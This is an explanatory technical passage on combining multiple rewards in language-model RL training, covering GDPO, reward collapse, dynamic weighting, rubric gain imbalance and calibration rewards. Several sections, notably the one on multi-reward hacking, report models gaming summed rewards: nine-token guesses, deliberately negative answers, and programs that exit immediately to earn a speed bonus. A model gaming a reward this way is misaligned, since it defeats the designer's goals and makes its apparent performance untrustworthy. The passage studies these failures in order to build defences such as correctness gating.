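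*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two versions of the model trained with different token limits. The official version had stricter limits, to reduce cost and delay. The other version, Speciale, reasoned for longer and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, where its score ranked second.

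## GDPO: how adding rewards together loses information

Training with a length reward also requires a reward for correct answers, and most of the systems described so far add their rewards together before GRPO computes advantages. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia showed that adding first can produce the same advantages for groups of responses that differ in important ways. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

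Before GDPO, the Dimension-level Reward Model normalised its three scores separately, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweighted rewards according to how much they varied, so that none dominated. Liu and colleagues worked out what goes wrong when rewards are added before they are normalised. Several training libraries, including Hugging Face's, now offer GDPO.

### Two rollouts, two yes-or-no rewards

Suppose a model attempts a question twice. Each attempt earns a point for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. As before, GRPO subtracts the mean of the totals from each total and divides the result by their standard deviation.

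If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are the same. The better attempt gets no extra credit for meeting both criteria instead of one. Totals of 1 and 2 also give ±0.71, and equal totals give advantages of zero. The six possible pairs of totals therefore produce only two sets of advantages, a loss of information known as reward collapse.

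*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explains the role of the denominator, which is the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of the total includes the covariances between the individual rewards, which are positive when the rewards rise and fall together. So when one attempt beats the other on both criteria, the standard deviation grows, and dividing by it cancels the larger difference in total reward.

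GDPO gives each reward its own advantage:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ) ÷ standard deviation of rₖ.

It then adds these up using the designer's weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ.

When the two attempts have totals of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, so only that reward contributes to their advantages, which are ±0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute ±0.71, so the attempt that meets both criteria gets an advantage of 1.41, twice that of the better attempt in the first case.

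The last step normalises across the batch, meaning all the rollouts for all the questions in one training step:

final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) ÷ (batch standard deviation of A + ε).

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This step stops the updates from growing as designers add rewards, and without it some of the team's runs failed to converge. The advantages for each question already add up to zero, so the batch mean is also zero and the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It therefore can't separate tied rollouts.

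For two rollouts, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation is simpler than GDPO and works just as well. Its advantages are ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2, the same ratio as with GDPO. But with more rollouts or more rewards, GDPO preserves many more distinctions than this variant.

Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on tool calling, where a model must name the right software function and fill in its inputs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division averaged 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. A likely reason is that the correctness score ranged from −3 to 3, while the format score ranged only from 0 to 1. When rollouts differ only in format, GRPO's division scales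 that small difference up to a full-sized advantage.

### When the separate advantages cancel

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three rollouts, in which the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every rollout has a total of 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. GDPO, they write, would give non-zero advantages. That is true of each reward separately, but not of their sum:

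| Rollout | First reward | Second reward | First advantage | Second advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | +1.15 | 0 |

With equal weights, GDPO gives no training signal here either. This happens whenever there are two yes-or-no rewards and every rollout earns exactly one of them, because the two rewards cancel once each is normalized. Unequal weights would produce a signal, but they would do so under GRPO too.

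GDPO can separate some rollouts with equal totals if one reward is rarer than the other in the group. Suppose that one of four rollouts is correct and two others are short:

| Rollout | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
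| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats the correct answer and the two short wrong ones alike. GDPO favours the correct one, but only because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. If two rollouts were correct but long and only one was wrong but short, the wrong one would get the higher advantage of +0.63.

Normalising each reward separately can remove a signal that GRPO keeps. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and a language score like R1's is 0.98 for the correct answers and 1.00 for the wrong ones, a difference of two words in a hundred. GRPO's totals are 1.98, 1.98, 1.00 and 1.00, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.87. GDPO gives them +0.87 for correctness and −0.87 for language, which add up to zero. With GRPO, such a small difference has this much influence only when the rollouts are otherwise tied. Giving language a much smaller weight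 would fix the problem, but the designer has to anticipate it.

### Mathematics with a 4,000-token limit

In its main experiment, the team gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct. The team trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long during training and 32,000 during testing.

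The 1.5B model learned the length limit within about 100 steps under both methods, and its correctness score dipped at the same time. The length reward is easier to earn because a model can stop early on any problem but can't solve every one. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness score began to decline and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness kept improving and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

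These are the 7B model's results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |

The model lost accuracy with both methods, but less with GDPO. The other two models also did worse on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO, and the 1.5B model fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with GDPO. GDPO therefore reduced the losses but didn't stop the easy reward from dominating the hard one.

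Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the evidence is stronger for better length control than for better accuracy. The 2.9-point difference for the 7B model on AIME amounts to 14 of 480 attempts (16 on each of 30 problems). Liu and colleagues averaged the tool-calling results over five runs but give only one result for each setting in mathematics. Two runs with the same reward in the length-penalty experiments ended 25 points apart, so GRPO's late decline might not recur in every run.

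### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

A designer who cares more about accuracy would naturally reduce the weight on the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned reward, which gives the length reward only if the answer is correct.

The table shows accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

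| Length reward | Method | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2%, 2.1% | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.3%, 4.9% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 54.7%, 3.9% |
| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3%, 29.2% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 56.8%, 51.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7%, 12.3% | 57.7%, 32.1% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight had little effect on length. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. A simple calculation shows how that works. Suppose that on some problem the model succeeds 80% of the time with long reasoning, which breaks the limit, and 60% of the time with short reasoning. These are the average rewards:

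| Weight on length | Long reasoning | Short reasoning, ordinary reward | Short reasoning, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Under the ordinary reward, short reasoning scores higher at all three weights. It loses 0.20 in correctness but always earns the full length reward, so long reasoning would score higher only if the weight were below 0.20. Under the conditioned reward, short reasoning earns the length reward only 60% of the time, and long reasoning scores higher at a weight of 0.25. On a harder problem, where long reasoning succeeds 30% of the time and short reasoning 10%, long reasoning scores higher under the conditioned reward even at a weight of 1, by 0.30 to 0.20. Under the ordinary reward, short reasoning would still score higher, by 1.10 to 0.30.

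The results fit this account. With the conditioned reward, the model no longer rushed to meet the length limit early in training, and its correctness score dipped only slightly. Lower weights also had a clearer effect on length. With a weight of 1, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model, and 12.3% of its responses exceeded the limit. The conditioned reward does more than prevent instant wrong guesses, which was the main reason for the correct-only length rewards discussed earlier.

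Conditioning also removes most of the ambiguity in the total. Under the ordinary reward, a total of 1 could mean a long correct answer or a short wrong one. Under the conditioned reward with equal weights, a wrong answer always scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1 and a short correct answer scores 2. The totals then rank responses in the order the designer wants, although GRPO's normalisation still changes the size of the gaps between them.

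This may be why the choice of method mattered less for accuracy once the team also lowered the weight of the conditioned reward. At a weight of 1, GDPO averaged 70.4% across the five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 68.3%. At 0.25, they averaged 71.2% and 70.6%. GDPO kept more responses within the limit at every weight. At 0.25, an average of 13.8% of its responses exceeded the limit, compared with 20.2% for GRPO.

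### Adding a third reward

Liu and colleagues then trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. They rewarded code for the share of tests it passed and gave the conditioned length reward to code that passed every test. In some runs, they added a third reward for code that compiled and ran without crashing.

With the first two rewards, GDPO's code passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO's on each of four benchmarks. With all three, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO had fewer crashes and fewer overlong responses on every benchmark. On CodeContests, for example, both passed 65.6% of tests. GDPO's code crashed 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for GRPO, and 15.8% of GDPO's responses were over the length limit, compared with 19.3% of GRPO's.

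Adding the third reward to GDPO reduced failures on all four benchmarks, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four, with the largest drop from 48.4% to 45.1%. A program earns this reward if it runs, even if its results are wrong, so this is another easy reward that can compete with correctness.

### Later tests and proposed repairs

The main criticism in *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an Alibaba team, is that separate advantages with opposite signs cancel when added together. Its method discards rollouts where this happens and makes smaller updates for questions with few rollouts left. A milder version discards a rollout only if most of its signal cancels.

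The Alibaba team tested it on tool calling with rewards for correctness and, unusually, for *longer* reasoning. GDPO did no better than GRPO. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 0.3 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.6 points lower for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.6 points lower for Llama3.1-8B. The strict filter beat the better of the two methods by 1.3 to 1.7 points, although each model's results varied by more than that between runs. When the team added a format reward, GDPO clearly beat GRPO on two of the three models.

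Discarding rollouts whose advantages conflict can also remove the best one. In the four-rollout example above, the correct answer has a positive advantage for correctness and a negative one for length, so the filter removes it. The filter also removes the two short wrong answers, leaving only the long wrong one.

In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in practice. With two rewards, 23% of the responses that the filter removed matched the reference's tool calls exactly. Whether the filter kept a response also depended on its group. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 rollouts changed the decision for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

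Their method recovers information from the discarded responses by comparing them in pairs. When one response is at least as good as the other on every reward and better on at least one, the method trains the model to prefer it. In the four-rollout example, the correct long answer would be preferred to the wrong long one. The method still couldn't rank the correct long answer against a wrong short one, because each is better on one reward.

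With two rewards, Qwen3-1.7B answered 65.0% of 597 tool-calling questions correctly after this training, compared with 62.5% with the Alibaba filter, 61.0% with GDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. The lead over the filter is about 15 questions in a single evaluation. With three rewards, Qwen3-4B scored lower with GDPO (62.3%) than with GRPO (64.2%).

Hu and colleagues keep GRPO's summed total and change only the denominator, replacing the covariances between rewards with correlations so that a reward with a large numerical range can't dominate it. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO averaged within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the 7B model. Their method beat both at every size, by 2.6 points over GDPO on the 7B model. But its formula gives totals of (0,1) and (0,2) the same advantages, ±0.5. The method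 therefore improved on GDPO without fixing the collapse GDPO was designed to fix, so the collapse may not be the main obstacle in every task.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to different kinds of reward in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to describe images, using scores between 0 and 1 for accuracy, completeness and writing quality. They proved that if such scores are added together first, GRPO treats any two responses with the same total identically, given the same competing rollouts.

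Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients, using rewards for each turn and for the whole conversation. They replaced standardised scores with ranks because one unusual rollout can give all the tied rollouts a negative advantage. Ranking only reduces this effect. If four rollouts score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the tied ones get −0.5 from standardisation and −0.33 from ranking. They also kept safety out of the sum. A conversation that breaks a safety rule gets a fixed negative advantage, which good scores elsewhere can't offset.

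The mathematics runs of Yuan and colleagues, in which GRPO learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, are a harder test of GDPO. With the same rewards and weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 52.5% accuracy after training with GDPO and 37.5% with GRPO, but it had scored 55.9% before training. PPO also adds the rewards first, but it uses a learned baseline instead of comparing rollouts within a group. It reached 54.3% accuracy, though its format score was only 53.5%, compared with GDPO's 86.2%. Adding rewards together therefore doesn't always make accuracy collapse, and the training algorithm matters too.

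*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, because it combines them before each update, which lets conflicting preferences interfere with one another. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, calls GDPO "the per-channel idea that failed". When a policy starts to hack a combination of rewards, Verma advises making the reward depend on correctness. The conditioned length reward, which under GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME score above its starting point, is one such change.

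## Choosing the weights: accuracy, conciseness and clarity

GDPO changes how training combines several rewards, but the designer still has to choose their weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, tried adjusting the weights while the model trains. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three scores, each 0 or 1:

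- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference.
- Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of earlier rollouts.
- Clarity is 1 if the response marks its steps with words such as "first", "second" and "third".

The clarity score is as crude as CESAR's keywords reward. A wrong solution to the jacket problem could earn it by numbering its incorrect steps. The conciseness score depends on the average length, so its target falls as responses get shorter.

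The team compared methods by their Pareto fronts. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. Suppose three versions of a model score 80% with 600 tokens, 85% with 900 tokens and 79% with 700 tokens. The 700-token version is not on the front, because the 600-token version is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. The other two are on the front, because one uses fewer tokens and the other is more accurate.

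### What fixed weights cannot reach

A weighted sum with fixed weights can miss part of the front. Suppose a designer has to choose among three policies, and every response from a policy gets the same two scores:

| Policy | Accuracy | Brevity | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but long | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
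| Brief but inaccurate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

If accuracy has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the accurate policy totals 0.1 + 0.8w and the brief one totals 0.9 − 0.8w. These totals add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The balanced policy totals 0.45 for any w, so it never has the highest total, even though neither of the other policies beats it on both criteria. On a graph of the two scores, it lies just below the straight line joining the other two policies, and a point below such a line never has the highest weighted sum. Multiplying each policy's two scores instead of adding them does rank the balanced policy first.

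How much this matters depends on what the user needs. A model that acted like the accurate policy half the time and like the brief one the other half would average 0.5 on both accuracy and conciseness, better than the balanced policy on each. But every response would be either very long or very inaccurate. If the designer multiplies the two scores for each response, the mixed model averages only 0.09.

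Changing the weights during training doesn't guarantee a balance of accuracy, conciseness and clarity, because every update still follows some weighted sum. The policy may be balanced at some points during training, and a designer can save those versions. But once the weights stop changing, the incentives are the same as with fixed weights.

### Two ways to adjust the weights

One of the methods that Lu and colleagues propose rewards training for extending the Pareto front. It measures the front by its hypervolume, the size of the region that the results on it dominate. With two criteria, a result of (0.6, 0.5) covers a rectangle with an area of 0.30. A new result of (0.8, 0.3) adds a strip of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. After each step, the method tests the model and multiplies every reward in the next step by

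0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume).

Here the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The multiplier is 0.59 for the example and 0.5 when the model adds nothing to the front.

This multiplier changes the size of the rewards but not the ratio between the weights, so it can't change which policy is best. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as it usually does, the multiplier cancels out. With GRPO and half the weight on accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened responses from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. These differences may just be variation between runs.

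The other method does change the balance. At each step it computes a gradient for each reward, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest. It then updates the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(k × influence)

influence = the reward's own gradient · the sum of all the gradients.

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way, and k sets the speed of the adjustment. A reward gains weight if the model can still learn a lot from it, or if learning it also helps with the others. For example, if the gradients for accuracy and clarity are both (1, 0) and the gradient for conciseness is (0, 1), the sum is (2, 1). Accuracy and clarity then each have an influence of 2, and conciseness has an influence of 1. With k at 0.1, equal weights of 0.333 become 0.344 for accuracy and clarity and 0.311 for conciseness.

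Conciseness loses weight in this example only because the other two rewards agree with each other. In training, the weight on conciseness similarly soon fell to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. Lu and colleagues also trained models on one reward at a time. The accuracy-only and clarity-only models stayed similar, while the conciseness-only model moved steadily away from both. The method therefore tends to give more weight to criteria that agree with the majority, which may not suit a user who wants short answers.

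The table shows GRPO results, averaged over the model versions on each Pareto front. The fixed weights are for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, in that order.

| Weights | Learning rate | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Falling | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Fixed, all equal | Falling | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | Falling | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
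| Adjusted by gradients | Falling | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | Constant | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |

Under the same settings, the gradient method shortened responses by more than a fifth without reducing accuracy. The last row comes from the team's hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate and the usual limit on the size of updates. In that experiment, fixed weights did about as well as the gradient method, so the training settings mattered about as much as the weighting. However, the team reports that the gradient method still gave the best trade-offs in wider tests that used the same constant learning rate for every method. It also reached its Pareto front about six steps sooner on average than fixed weights, but a run took 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method.

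A model trained with PAMA, a rival method for balancing gradients, scored only 36% and produced nearly 2,000 tokens per response. The team had to rebuild PAMA from its published description, so this result is weak evidence against it.

Doubling the fixed weight on accuracy hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the three criteria conflicted little on these problems. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, shortening responses lowered accuracy, and adjusting the weights helped little.

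### Giving more weight to rewards that lag

The conflict was much sharper in the runs of Yuan and colleagues, where short, tidy, wrong answers came to dominate. They attribute this to profile aliasing, their term for the information lost when rewards are added together. It can lead to shortcut lock-in, in which the easy rewards improve first and responses that earn only those rewards fill the rollouts. Correct answers then become so rare that training has few of them to reinforce.

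Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights from three signals:

- shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all the rewards' means − this reward's mean))
- volatility = 1 + this reward's standard deviation ÷ its mean
- progress = softplus(−5 × recent change in this reward's mean).

The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to x for large positive ones. AMRP multiplies the three signals for each reward and scales the results so that the weights average 1.

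Suppose 20% of rollouts are correct, 95% have the right format, 95% are short enough, and these rates are steady. The weights are then about 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails both other tests scores 2.78, and a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 0.22. With equal weights of 1, they would score 1 and 2. Volatility adds less information than its name suggests, because for a yes-or-no reward it depends only on the mean and rises as the mean falls.

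With AMRP, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 60.7% accuracy after GRPO training, compared with 37.5% under equal weights and 55.9% before training. But it scored lower than the equal-weights model on format (70.2% against 94.4%) and length (69.3% against 94.2%). A designer who valued the three criteria equally would prefer the equal-weights model. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base gained 2.7 points of accuracy over equal weights with little loss in format or length, both of which stayed above 97%.

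Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, which gave 45.9%. Starting from those weights and letting AMRP adjust them gave 57.4%. They did not test fixed weights as uneven as 2.78 to 0.11, so some of AMRP's advantage may come from weighting accuracy more heavily rather than from adjusting the weights.

The method also helped when models answered questions from supplied passages, where a reward for citations had been crowding out correctness. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 65.3% for correctness with AMRP and 14.8% with equal weights.

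### When the sum prefers the wrong policy

In October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues formally defined this kind of failure in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They compare the combined reward used in training with a true reward that represents what the designer wants. The combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy scores lower on the combined reward but higher on the true reward. This can happen even when each reward in the sum is sensible by itself.

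Their theoretical model offers a policy an easy and a hard way of working. The easy way always earns the brevity reward, and its answer is also correct with probability η. The hard way earns both rewards with probability η. The rest of the time it is never brief, and it is correct with probability ρ. If the two rewards are simply added, the easy way leads by

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ).

If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the easy way is right 10% of the time and earns 1.10 on average, while the hard way is right 91% of the time and earns 1.01. The easy way earns more because a model can be sure of being brief but not of being correct. Li and colleagues prove that, in this case, GRPO's average updates lead to the easy way from any starting point. The result holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher score for earning one of them than for earning neither.

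Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the designer values. If the designer's true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the easy way is worth 0.19 and the hard way 0.83, so a model that takes the easy way has hacked the sum. If the designer values both equally, the easy way is better.

The team tested this on hard mathematics problems with two extra rewards. One paid for responses under 200 tokens. The other paid for negative final answers, an artificial flaw that is useless on about 95% of the problems. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had four attempts at each problem for Pass@4:

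| Training reward | With brevity: Pass@4 | Tokens | With negative answers: Pass@4 | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two scores | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Each reward normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Extra reward only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

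Nine tokens is just enough for a guess without any reasoning. After training on the summed reward, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. It replied only that the answer was 1, but the correct remainder is 4.

Taking the lower of the two scores identified the balanced policy among the three earlier ones, but it failed here because, with yes-or-no scores, it is the same as multiplying them. It gives no reward for a correct solution of 300 tokens, so on problems that need that much working, a model can get a reward only by guessing.

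Giving the extra reward a small weight did not reliably prevent problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4B model did not learn to give negative answers for the reward, but Qwen3-1.7B did. In a group without any correct answers, GRPO's division makes even a tiny bonus count as much as a large one. AMRP might do worse, because it gives the most weight to the reward that lags furthest behind. That would be the flawed reward, since the untrained models gave negative answers less than 1% of the time.

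The team's defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the extra reward depend on correctness:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × extra) ÷ (1 + λ).

Here λ sets how much the extra reward counts, and the team used 1. When the extra reward is for brevity, the gated reward ranks responses in the same order as the conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments. Gating also worked for programming. When the team added a reward for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds and weighted it equally with correctness, the 4B model learned to write programs that exit immediately, and Pass@4 was 10.8%. With gating, Pass@4 was 58.5%, close to the 59.3% from rewarding correctness alone.

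The defence adds a way to choose which reward should control the others. It trains a copy of the model on each reward separately for 300 steps and selects the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that large changes indicate shortcuts. This method picked correctness in every test. It could choose the wrong reward if the model already earns one nearly all the time, such as a reward for writing in English, because training on it would change almost nothing. Most designers know which reward matters most and can skip this step.

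Lu and colleagues also rewarded brevity in wrong answers, but their model didn't collapse. Based on the theory, this may be because Qwen3-8B solved more than 80% of their problems, so correctness was nearly as easy to earn as brevity, and many of its correct solutions could also be short.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

With rubrics, even equal weights may not give the criteria equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". They define a criterion's reward gain as

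gain = average score when a response meets the criterion − average score when it doesn't.

A judge's score for a criterion rises when a response meets it, and this gain is larger for some criteria than for others. On one dataset, Mistral-7B's gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the designer averages the scores of K criteria, meeting one raises the reward by its gain divided by K, so criteria with larger gains affect the reward more.

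Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 5. Response A meets the two with gains of 10 and 5, and response B meets only the one with a gain of 30. A should rank higher because it meets more criteria. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two rewards into three parts:

A's reward − B's reward = base signal + imbalance + noise.

The base signal is what the score difference between A and B would be if every criterion had the average gain of 15, which is 15 × (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = +5. The imbalance comes from how far each gain lies from that average, which gives (−5 − 10 − 15) ÷ 3 = −10. Without noise, the two add up to −5, so A scores 5 points below B. If A had met the criteria with gains of 30 and 10, and B only the one with a gain of 5, the imbalance would have helped A by about 6.7 points. Mistral-7B's scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favoured the better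 response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

When the researchers rescaled the scores so that all the gains were equal, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels, which a designer wouldn't normally have. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If the scores for a criterion typically vary by 5 points for no good reason, dividing by a gain of 30 reduces that variation to 0.17, but dividing by a gain of 5 reduces it only to 1, which is as large as the difference between meeting the criterion and failing it.

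Their alternative is to clip extreme scores so that no criterion can dominate through one very large score. For each group of responses, the method sorts the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer median. Clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2%, and from 14.9% to 16.1% on a harder dataset. A better judge helped far more. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge raised the harder dataset's figure to 37.0% without any clipping.

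Clipping made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, three times with each method. On a writing benchmark scored from 10 to 100, the model averaged 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped ones.

They also found that the importance weights supplied with one dataset often failed to improve the rankings. But they judged the rankings by how many criteria each response met, which treats all criteria as equally important. Importance weights are meant to produce a different order, so this test gives little evidence of whether the weights are useful.

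### Rewarding accurate confidence

Some pairs of rewards involve no such conflict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted models to state how confident they are, because a reward for correctness alone pays the same for a lucky guess as for knowledge. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and pays

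reward = correct − (q − correct)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² grows with p, the most likely answer still has the highest expected reward. If the model's two candidate answers have a 60% and a 30% chance of being correct, their maximum expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the first would reduce its expected reward to 0.20.

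A reward for calibration alone would lack this property because, as Damani and colleagues point out, a model could score perfectly by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, that strategy earns 0, less than any answer with some chance of being right would earn.

The likeliest answer is guaranteed to have the highest expected reward if the weight of the squared-error penalty is at most 1. With a weight of 2, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p). An answer with a 30% chance would then get −0.12, less than the 0 for a surely wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.

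The form of the penalty matters too. Another common measure for forecasts adds ln(q) to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. The best confidence is again p, which makes the expected reward

p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0 + ln(1) = 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. An answer needs about a 65% chance of being correct to beat that strategy. A larger weight on correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

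The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA with some necessary passages missing. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other benchmarks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
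| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR removed almost all of this error but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.9% and 72.7%).

A model could also get a low calibration error by stating 62% confidence for every question. RLCR did somewhat better than that. Its model was more confident in a right HotpotQA answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also remained overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, sometimes giving high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

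RLCR produced longer responses than correctness-only training, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92, largely because the model analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When told to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty barely improved its calibration, leaving an error of 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

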